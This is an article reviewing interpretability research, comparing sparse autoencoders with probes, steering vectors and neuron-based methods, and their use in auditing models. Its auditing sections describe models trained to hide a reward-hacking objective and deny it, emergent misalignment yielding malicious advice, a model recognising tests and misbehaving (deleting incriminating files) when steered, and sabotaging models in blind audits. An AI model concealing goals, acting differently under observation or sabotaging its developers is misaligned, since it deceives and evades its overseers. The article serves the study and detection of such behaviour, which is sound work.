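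The same difference complicates the best-known positive results. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) summed each latent's values over all tokens, set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the results for all latents. On toxic language in five languages, this gave F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on the last token's activation. The autoencoder features also did better at predicting whether Gemma 2 9B would answer a factual question correctly, and features from the 2B model predicted this nearly as well as features from the 9B model itself.

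A toxic word can appear anywhere in a text, so a last-token probe is a weak baseline for detecting toxicity. Gallifant and colleagues did not test a probe that reads every token's activation. Pooling may not explain the whole disagreement, though. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies examined pooling, and that they also differed in their data, latent selection and classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant gain from converting latents to ones and zeros. Settling the matter would require running the two-direction probe on the toxicity data.

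### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same concepts. The concepts were descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, 500 from each of four places across the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote texts expressing each concept, and Gemma's ordinary answers served as negative examples, for a total of 144 training examples per concept. The detection test also included harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

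The simplest method, the difference of means, subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones:

w = mean(positive) − mean(negative).

One detects the concept by taking the dot product of an activation with w, and steers towards it by adding a multiple of w to the activations.

The steering test measured how well each method could add the concept to answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. The researchers chose each method's steering strength on half of the instructions and evaluated the method on the other half.

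| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent that the description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
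| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The detection scores reflect the quality of the descriptions more than that of the dictionary. When researchers use the latent that the concept's description came from, the AUC is 0.695. When they use the training examples to find the best latent, it rises to 0.917, only 0.025 below the difference of means. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the poor results. Counting words did about as well as the best latent, so the vocabulary of the generated texts probably revealed the concepts.

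However, choosing a latent with labels did not improve steering. The linear probe was even worse at steering, although it was among the best detectors. The reason may be the one illustrated by the earlier example, with "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Adding the "cat" probe's weights, (1, −0.75), to an activation adds 1.56 of "cat" but also removes 0.94 of "happy", which should have stayed the same. The difference of means avoids this if the cat texts and the other texts are equally happy on average, because the happiness then cancels and leaves a multiple of (1, 0).

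AxBench claims in its title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", but for steering, the large gap was between editing activations and the usual ways of controlling a model. The difference of means beat the latents by 0.07 on a scale with a maximum of 2, and most of that advantage came from the earlier of the two layers tested in each model. Prompting beat both by more than 0.6. These models had been trained to follow prompts, so prompting was a strong baseline for any method that edits activations.

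### Steering the language of an answer

The gap between the difference of means and a dictionary looks much wider in *CLaS-Bench* (2026). The benchmark has 70 open questions in 32 languages, and the model must answer each in a chosen language, which may differ from the question's. The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of answers in the right language and a rating of their relevance. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference of means scored 84.5 and its sparse autoencoder counterpart scored 42.3. Editing language-specific neurons scored 80.1, and an instruction such as "Respond in German" scored 67.7.

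The autoencoder version averages the latents' values over text in each language, adds the difference between the two averages to the latents, and decodes. No step picks out the latents that represent language. Because the decoder is linear, the decoded difference is

D(f̄_target − f̄_source) = w − (ē_target − ē_source),

where D holds the decoder directions, f̄ is the average list of latent values, ē is the average reconstruction error and w is the ordinary difference of means. If the autoencoder made the same average error in every language, the two methods would push in exactly the same direction. The comparison therefore mostly tests how much of the difference between languages the reconstruction preserves, and hardly tests individual latents at all. The reconstruction may preserve little of it for languages that were rare in the autoencoder's training text, which is one of the explanations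 that *CLaS-Bench* offers. The autoencoder version scored 85.4 for Chinese and 10.0 for Japanese.

The methods were also applied at different layers, the difference of means at layer 20 and the autoencoder version at layer 25. The gap therefore cannot be attributed to the dictionary alone, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also note. An autoencoder existed for layer 20, so the two methods could have been compared there.

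Both methods nominally used a strength of 5, which is the length of the push in activation space for the difference of means, but the length of the change to the list of latent values for the autoencoder. If that change falls equally on two latents whose directions have a cosine of c, the resulting push has length 5√(1 + c), which is 6.1 for c = 0.5 and 3.5 for c = −0.5. The paper is also inconsistent about the autoencoder's strength, since its analysis of strengths found 15 best but its list of final settings gives 5.

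The errors are consistent with steering that was too weak. Only 29.5% of the autoencoder version's answers were in the right language, compared with 83.5% for the difference of means, but the relevance of its answers was still 74.3%. The model mostly kept answering sensibly in the wrong language. The benchmark cites other work in which changing a single latent switched the output language with up to 90% success, so a dictionary can do much better at this task with the right latent.

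The prompting result is also specific to one model. On Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, the same instruction scored 90.2 and the difference of means scored 83.1. Nobody had published autoencoders for that model.

### Choosing latents by what they do

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench undersold sparse autoencoders by relying on bad descriptions. They replaced the descriptions with tags that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" or "alcohol". Their procedure has four steps:

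1. For every latent and every post, compute the share of tokens on which the latent fires.
2. Predict that a post has a given tag if this share exceeds a threshold, and score the predictions with a version of F1 that does not depend on how common the tag is.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, and drop latents that score low on a separate test of how strongly they affect the output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

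They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents, choosing a strength for each one, and scored the answers by AxBench's rules. Results for several forums matched the score of about 0.6 that AxBench had reported for LoRA on that model, though prompting still did better. AxBench's own latents had scored below 0.2. Random latents with their old descriptions scored about as badly as in AxBench, which suggests that the new selection improved the scores.

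Better selection thus closes much of the gap, but the test was easier in one respect. AxBench fixed the concepts first and then tested each method on them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the concepts that the dictionary represents best and kept only those. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but not that it contains one for the particular concept a user wants. They also took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running it on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have as well. The procedure did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

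A steered answer can get a middling score and still be odd. With the latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which earned 1.5 out of 2. The judge also scored some answers too low, giving no credit for the concept "spain" when the model switched to Spanish. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking what a latent means than for controlling a product.

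In at least one case, a dictionary performed best. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that ablating latents stopped a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, while harming its other abilities less than the alternatives did. They had little labelled data, which favours a method that needs few labels. A dictionary should also capture this concept easily, since regular expressions look unlike any other code.

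### DeepMind's harmful-intent test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test in which a classifier had to recognise harmful requests, including those with a jailbreak (text meant to get round the model's refusals). To make the task harder, they also turned harmful-looking requests into innocent ones, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained.

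They used 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples, and tested generalisation on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent disguises that had not appeared in training. All the classifiers worked on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and these were the results:

- An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- A probe on one latent could not even fit the training data.
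- A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but was distinctly worse on the new ones.
- Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.
- An ordinary linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions was also significantly worse on the new examples.

A probe on 20 latents could fail because 20 are too few. But a probe on the reconstruction can use everything the dictionary kept, and it also did worse, so the autoencoder had discarded some information about harmful intent.

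The comparison slightly favoured the ordinary probes, because the researchers had used latents to find and remove accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. An ordinary probe could have learned to detect those differences instead of harmfulness. The researchers think they might have found the differences without latents, given more time.

The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say that the harmful-intent result alone would not have justified this. They also cite negative results from other projects on probing, steering and unlearning; known faults of latents, such as absorption and low sensitivity; and the scarcity of convincing successes. They argue that if the method were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which it beats the alternatives. The evidence is not fully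 independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this report and the study of 113 tasks.

The team still expected the method to help with exploring puzzling behaviour, but thought the field had over-invested in it and turned to other subjects, such as comparing models and studying models trained to deceive. It nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 that December. In the same month, Nanda (2025) argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for choosing methods by their results on measurable tasks tied to safety, and cited a case at Anthropic in which simple steering had worked better than more complex techniques. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the 113-task study, similarly considers work on more ambitious autoencoders reasonable, as long as nobody confuses this with a belief that the current ones are great.

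### Objections to the comparisons

Sam Marks, who also works on interpretability, objected that probing with a few latents is the wrong test, because even a perfect dictionary, with every concept in its own latent and nothing missing, might not yield classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. The experiments test whether a classifier does better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, and Marks saw no strong reason to expect that. This is a good objection to conclusions drawn from the probes on 20 latents, but it is weaker against the probe on reconstructions, which did not depend on picking a few latents.

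One of the DeepMind researchers replied that results close to an ordinary probe's would have been good enough. The gap was large enough to suggest that the dictionary had not captured the right concept, or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

Another commenter defended dictionaries by arguing that a probe learns whatever definition of "harmful" its labels contain, while the model may use a slightly different concept. A latent that captured the model's concept exactly would then score lower than the probe on the benchmark, even though it was more accurate about the model. The commenter suggested that a fairer test would be how well each method predicts what the model does, such as whether it will refuse. None of these detection studies ran this test for harmful requests.

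Defenders also point out that labelled methods learn from examples of the target concept, whereas an autoencoder learns its directions without labels. This matters for the autoencoder's score of 0.695 in AxBench, which used no labelled examples. It matters less for the probing tests by Kantamneni and by DeepMind, which used labels to choose the latents and train the classifier on them. In those tests the autoencoder's only disadvantage was that its directions were already fixed, which is supposed to be an advantage of a reusable dictionary.

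Marks thinks a fairer way to use a dictionary is to have people read the latents' descriptions and decide which latents a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had done this in the experiment on which SAEBench based its test of spurious correlation removal. They picked out the gender latents by hand, without the examples labelled for gender that an ordinary probe would need. Deleting gendered words from the texts was later found to work well too, and Marks accepts that this suggests the task was easier than it had seemed.

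Labeled examples are now cheap to generate. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each one. At that price, 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts, the number of latents in a small dictionary, would cost under $140. But someone still has to list the concepts, and Wu and colleagues took theirs from the descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's latents.

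## Using features to find behaviour nobody specified in advance

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that much of the disagreement about dictionaries comes down to whether researchers already know which concept they are looking for. Someone who wants to detect toxic text can label examples of it, but someone who wants to find out what is wrong with a model doesn't yet know what to label. Researchers start with a known concept in the probing and steering tests, where simpler methods usually won. In the studies that went well, they were trying to discover the concept.

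An "unknown" concept in this sense can be ordinary. Surprise is a familiar idea, for example, but an editor may not know whether surprising headlines get more clicks.

The argument is plausible. A reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activation does, so a well-trained classifier gains little from using it. But a dictionary adds a list of concepts to choose from, and the list is short enough for a program to search.

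### Patterns in large text collections

The best evidence that Peng and colleagues give comes from news headlines, each with a measure of how much engagement it received. Movva and colleagues looked for properties that predict engagement:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, with one vector for each text.
2. They selected the latents that best predicted engagement.
3. A language model described these latents, and each description became a hypothesis about what makes readers respond.

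They compared this with topic models, counts of short phrases, choosing coordinates of the embeddings directly, and prompting a language model for hypotheses. In this fair comparison, the dictionary produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Once a hypothesis is in words, anyone can check it without the dictionary by labelling headlines for the concept and comparing engagement between those that have it and those that don't. The check should use new headlines, because even if none of 10,000 latents had anything to do with engagement, about 500 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

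Peng and colleagues argue that this lets discovery tolerate less accurate latents than detection can. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests is a bad detector, but it can still suggest the right hypothesis, and the new labels will then cover the cases it missed. However, this only protects against false discoveries, and no later step will recover a concept that has no latent. Uncommon concepts are the most likely to lack a latent, as Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries showed, so a search for rare problems is most likely to fail at the first step.

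Other researchers have used the same approach to compare models. Tjuatja and Neubig found that the 13-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo2 was better than the 7-billion version at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", a difference that evaluators would probably not have thought to test. Movva and colleagues also studied the human judgments that developers use to train chatbots, and found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. But a language model can also compare two models simply by reading their outputs and listing the differences. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kempf and colleagues that found such simple baselines competitive for this task.

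The other success that Peng and colleagues discuss at length is about a model's internal planning. After a first line of verse ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active in Claude Haiku 3.5 before it wrote the second line, which ended in that word. Interventions supported the conclusion that the model was planning its rhyme. The researchers used close relatives of sparse autoencoders, and Peng and colleagues don't describe any comparison with other methods for this case. Their contrast between known and unknown concepts is therefore partly a contrast between tests with strong baselines and successes with few or no baselines. They accept that dictionaries may also prove useful for known concepts.

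### A model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a problem and another group tries to find it. The best-known example is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to have a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores were meant to encourage, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of them found the objective. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to find the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

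The organisers knew the right answer, so the finding needs no further confirmation. But the result can't show how much the dictionary contributed, because four teams are too few, their skills differed, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the audit. The auditors also had other useful techniques, such as making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

Anthropic made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled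 water too often, and it confirmed this by testing the model.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning the game. An outside auditor may not have the training data, but agents using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, later succeeded without it. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so success rates may be lower on a new case.

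AuditBench is a much broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

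The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a second model write many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Similar tools reached 53.2% by generating user messages and 51.6% by forcing the start of a reply. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

The dictionary did help with one of the models that were sceptical about regulating AI when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary, where it got ideas for what to ask about from latents for AI governance and criticism of government. But the two best text-based tools each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

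In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Latents for the format of competitive programming problems were active, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of turning the clue into a hypothesis. A better investigator might get more out of the same dictionary.

The results also depend on how the tool selects latents. It ran 50 general prompts, took the 50 most active latents at each token, and removed positions where the latents had no common theme. It didn't compare the model with the version before fine-tuning, so latents that are always active can dominate the list even if fine-tuning hardly changed them. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against methods that look for changes between the two versions.

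### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI's researchers did look for changes. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law or cars. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

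Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They then narrowed these down:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They kept 1,000.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
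3. They pushed the misaligned models the opposite way along each of the ten directions, which made them less misaligned.
4. They read the texts that activated these latents most strongly.

The most powerful latent had come tenth in the ranking. It fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Most of the others relate to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the model learned such characters from its original training text, and that further training on bad advice makes it act like one of them, including in ways unrelated to the advice.

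Steering in both directions is good evidence that these latents can control the behaviour, but by the standards Lamsiyah and colleagues propose, it is only moderate evidence about the mechanism.

The other nine latents ranked between 31st and 573rd, so reading only the top few would have missed them. The steering test found them, but it needs a grader already set up to detect misalignment, so this part of the search was for a known behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the behaviour was easy to reproduce and that they were comparing a model before and after a short period of training.

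Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. This is closer to real discovery, since a person can read a hundred descriptions. But that person would have to recognise the four important ones without knowing how the model had changed, and they don't know how well someone could identify the cause from the list without an evaluation.

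A simpler method found a direction with much the same effect. Soligo and colleagues computed the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers, and adding this vector to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned. Removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that such a direction can be extracted before any model has become misaligned, and that matched random directions are an essential control. The paper also reports that independently trained models end up with nearly the same direction.

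The dictionary added a readable explanation, because it came with texts about villains and sarcastic fan fiction, which an average difference doesn't provide. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with the dictionary than with simpler methods. However, some reasoning models trained to give bad answers wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona", so reading that reasoning could have led to the same idea for those models.

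Fine-tuning also changes latents for harmless reasons. Training on car advice will raise latents for cars whether or not the advice is good. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares a model trained on bad data with one trained on good data from the same field, so that these changes cancel out. It takes the 200 latents that rose most in each field, and a person then chooses among them using the latents' descriptions.

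Wang and colleagues hope that latents could give an early warning of misalignment. The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Models became misaligned only when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad. The latent also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that was trained to cheat on programming tests and had a misalignment score of zero. However, the problem could be noticed without the dictionary, because other behavioural tests showed that this model had become more deceptive. The latent also perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones, but the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents, so an independent test would need new models.

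### Assessments before release

Anthropic made a similar comparison shortly before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *System Card* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's middle layer partway through the later stages of training. The researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one on scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving.

Latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among those that rose most. This suggested that the model had become better at recognising artificial tests, which could make its good behaviour in them misleading. The top-ten lists also contained latents for word fragments, colons in data files and JavaScript code, so people had to decide which changes mattered. The latents hardly changed on ordinary documents.

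The researchers used 100 scenarios to find out whether the suspicion affected behaviour. In one, the model could delete incriminating files before a compliance scan. Without intervention, the model said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then steered it away from ten latents, four from the comparison and six found in other ways. Every intervention made it mention tests less often. With most of them, the rate of misbehaviour stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5%, and the highest rate was 8 or 9%.

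Steering the model just as strongly along the directions of ten random latents reduced its mentions of tests less and caused no misbehaviour, so steering strength alone does not explain the result. However, the 1% difference in misbehaviour is a single response, and the researchers chose the steering strengths by trial and error.

Anthropic also tried four directions that needed no dictionary. For one of them, the researchers subtracted the model's activation for "The following is a real scenario" from its activation for "The following is a fictional scenario". All four had the same kinds of effects as the latents. Someone has to think of the contrast first, but that was not difficult here, because the model's outputs had already included statements that it might be in a test.

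Another method also found the change without a dictionary. Each version of the model gives every possible next token a score, and the researchers exaggerated the difference between versions by using

new score + α × (new score − old score).

With α = 1, the model mentioned tests more often and earlier in its answers, so the behaviour was visible without the dictionary. The dictionary gave the researchers further directions to test and evidence that the model's suspicion could matter even when the model didn't express it.

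In 2026, Anthropic tried using latents, along with other interpretability methods, in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April of that year. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, the Mythos Preview assessment used gradients to estimate which latents affected the model's behaviour, instead of relying only on how active they were. The latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", but such a label is only a reason to investigate further.

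### Counting the failed searches

When a search finds no latent for deception, the result is hard to interpret. The model may not be deceptive, the dictionary may lack the right latent, or the latent may be listed with a poor description. It is much harder to write a paper about such a result than about a latent that was found, so published cases probably make the method look more effective than it is.

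AuditBench shows how large the distortion from selective reporting can be. If Sheshadri and colleagues had published the AI regulation case without the results for the other models, it would have looked like a breakthrough.

A fair test would fix the models and the method of choosing latents in advance, then count every search. It would give a second group the same time and model access, but simpler tools instead of the dictionary. For searches like OpenAI's, those tools should include average differences between activations. Minder and colleagues found that an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning could identify the subject of the training data much better than one that could only prompt the model.

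The test should also count false alarms. Every model in AuditBench has something to find, and a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. In a real audit, somebody has to follow up all ten. Anthropic has designed a blind audit in which three of the five models sabotage the company's work and two are harmless, and a person working with an AI agent has to say which are which. Running it with one group that has a dictionary and one that doesn't would show whether latents help auditors tell the sabotaging models from the harmless ones or just give them more things to suspect.

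Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in a model's activations. Three tools for reading activations, including the natural language autoencoder, had each helped in auditing games on fine-tuned models. In a different test, Anthropic let an AI predictor use one of these tools up to five times. With any of the three, the predictor did no better than one that saw only the transcripts. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

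Finally, the comparison should include the compute and time needed to train the dictionary and read its latents. This counts heavily against a dictionary that researchers use for only one search. But the same dictionary can help answer many questions, which Lamsiyah and colleagues consider one of the better reasons to train one. For a developer that assesses many versions of a model, the relevant figure would be the number of confirmed problems per hour of work across all the assessments, with and without the dictionary.

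## Neurons and written descriptions as alternatives to a learned dictionary

Researchers have to train a dictionary and describe its latents before they can search it. In 2026, some tried to skip this work by going back to the network's own neurons. Others trained language models to describe an activation directly in sentences.

### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

In Llama 3 and Qwen3, two families of open language models, each MLP neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and one output vector, w. For an input x, the neuron's activation is

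a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e^(−s)),

and the neuron adds a × w to the residual stream. SiLU(s) is close to s when s is large and positive, and it never falls below −0.28, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of u · x decides the sign of a. A neuron with an activation of 3 adds 3w, and one with an activation of −3 subtracts 3w, which can have an entirely different effect. Researchers therefore describe the two signs separately and call each one a pole of the neuron.

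### The case that neurons are already readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field gave up on neurons because it misread a few early examples. Cammarata helped find the best known of these, a circuit studied with Chris Olah in 2019 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The two thought the network was storing the car in this combination so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit that shows the same thing.

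The image network InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable, although the smallest should have been the hardest to interpret if a shortage of neurons forced unrelated things to share one. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars, much as a latent splits when a dictionary grows.

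This is good evidence about InceptionV1, which had supplied much of the original case for superposition, but it doesn't establish the same for language models. Even if superposition were ruled out in language models, their neurons might still not be interpretable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be at right angles to each other and still not line up with the neurons.

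For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of the poles had a single main function, though many also had minor offshoots on related subjects. Around 7% had two related functions, and the other 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Automated work that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though on an older model and with weaker tools.

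The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation is counted. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, so a lower threshold makes it look less specific. The method can also understate a neuron's specificity. Some of this neuron's firings seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", and the tool missed the connection because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata warns against treating the figure as precise and included it partly because early readers wanted a rough number.

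Whether a neuron does one job also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns related to its earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why one neuron detects all three, but someone who sees it fire still can't tell which one is present. Two people could agree on every fact about this neuron and count its jobs differently. Annotators once saw a pattern in 82% of random directions in BERT, so a high share of meaningful-looking neurons is weak evidence unless the share for random directions is much lower.

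### Removing weak activations and predicting strong ones

A description is more convincing if it predicts something. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The experts chosen for a token together have 4,096 neurons in each layer. When they kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

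The remaining neurons need descriptions. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive each strong activation and which later neurons it affects, then group activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode or one whose causal effect far outweighs the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by circuit is a better way to count a neuron's functions than judging by eye whether two texts seem related, but someone still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to share a mode.

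AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge who saw only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values into the network recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored. If that maximum were 0.8 units of damage, the simulation would have restored 0.58.
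- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test has the same weakness as SAEBench's detection test, since random text is easy to reject. The second is stricter because it measures whether the description captures what the network depends on. Both work best on strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic and claim only that a short description covers the activations that matter most.

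### What neurons write

An older objection to neurons is that they fire on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what a neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

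They read the vector a neuron writes with the J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian records how small changes at one point in a network affect a later point. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one matrix per layer, which translates a vector in that layer into likely words. The average can be noisy, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, got more reliable readings by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings.

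Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another would not count, although people would usually call it polysemantic, so the result is compatible with much of the older evidence. It shows that a neuron's contribution in a given context usually has a single meaning, which is enough for explaining one answer but not for treating the neuron as a detector for a single concept.

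They also tested two other objections by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a researcher may not need a new vocabulary for each layer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but people could still interpret those neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact.

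### How many neurons a model needs

The 2.9% result comes from one model. A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLPs. They fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose:

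| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Nobody can examine 286,000 neurons to understand how a model processes one token. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete account of the model's computation, but it matters less for explaining a single answer, since most of these neurons will have little effect on that answer.

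The rise also doesn't show that individual neurons are harder to describe in larger models, because part of it may come from the budget. At 2.9% of the loss, the budget allows an increase of 0.10 for a model with a loss of 3.5, but only 0.07 for one with a loss of 2.5. Dictionaries have a scaling problem too. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

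The group also found that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is active for every token. This expert has 512 neurons per layer, and counting them, the model kept 832 of 4,608 neurons per layer, or 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. The model is still sparse, but Goodfire's headline number overstates how sparse.

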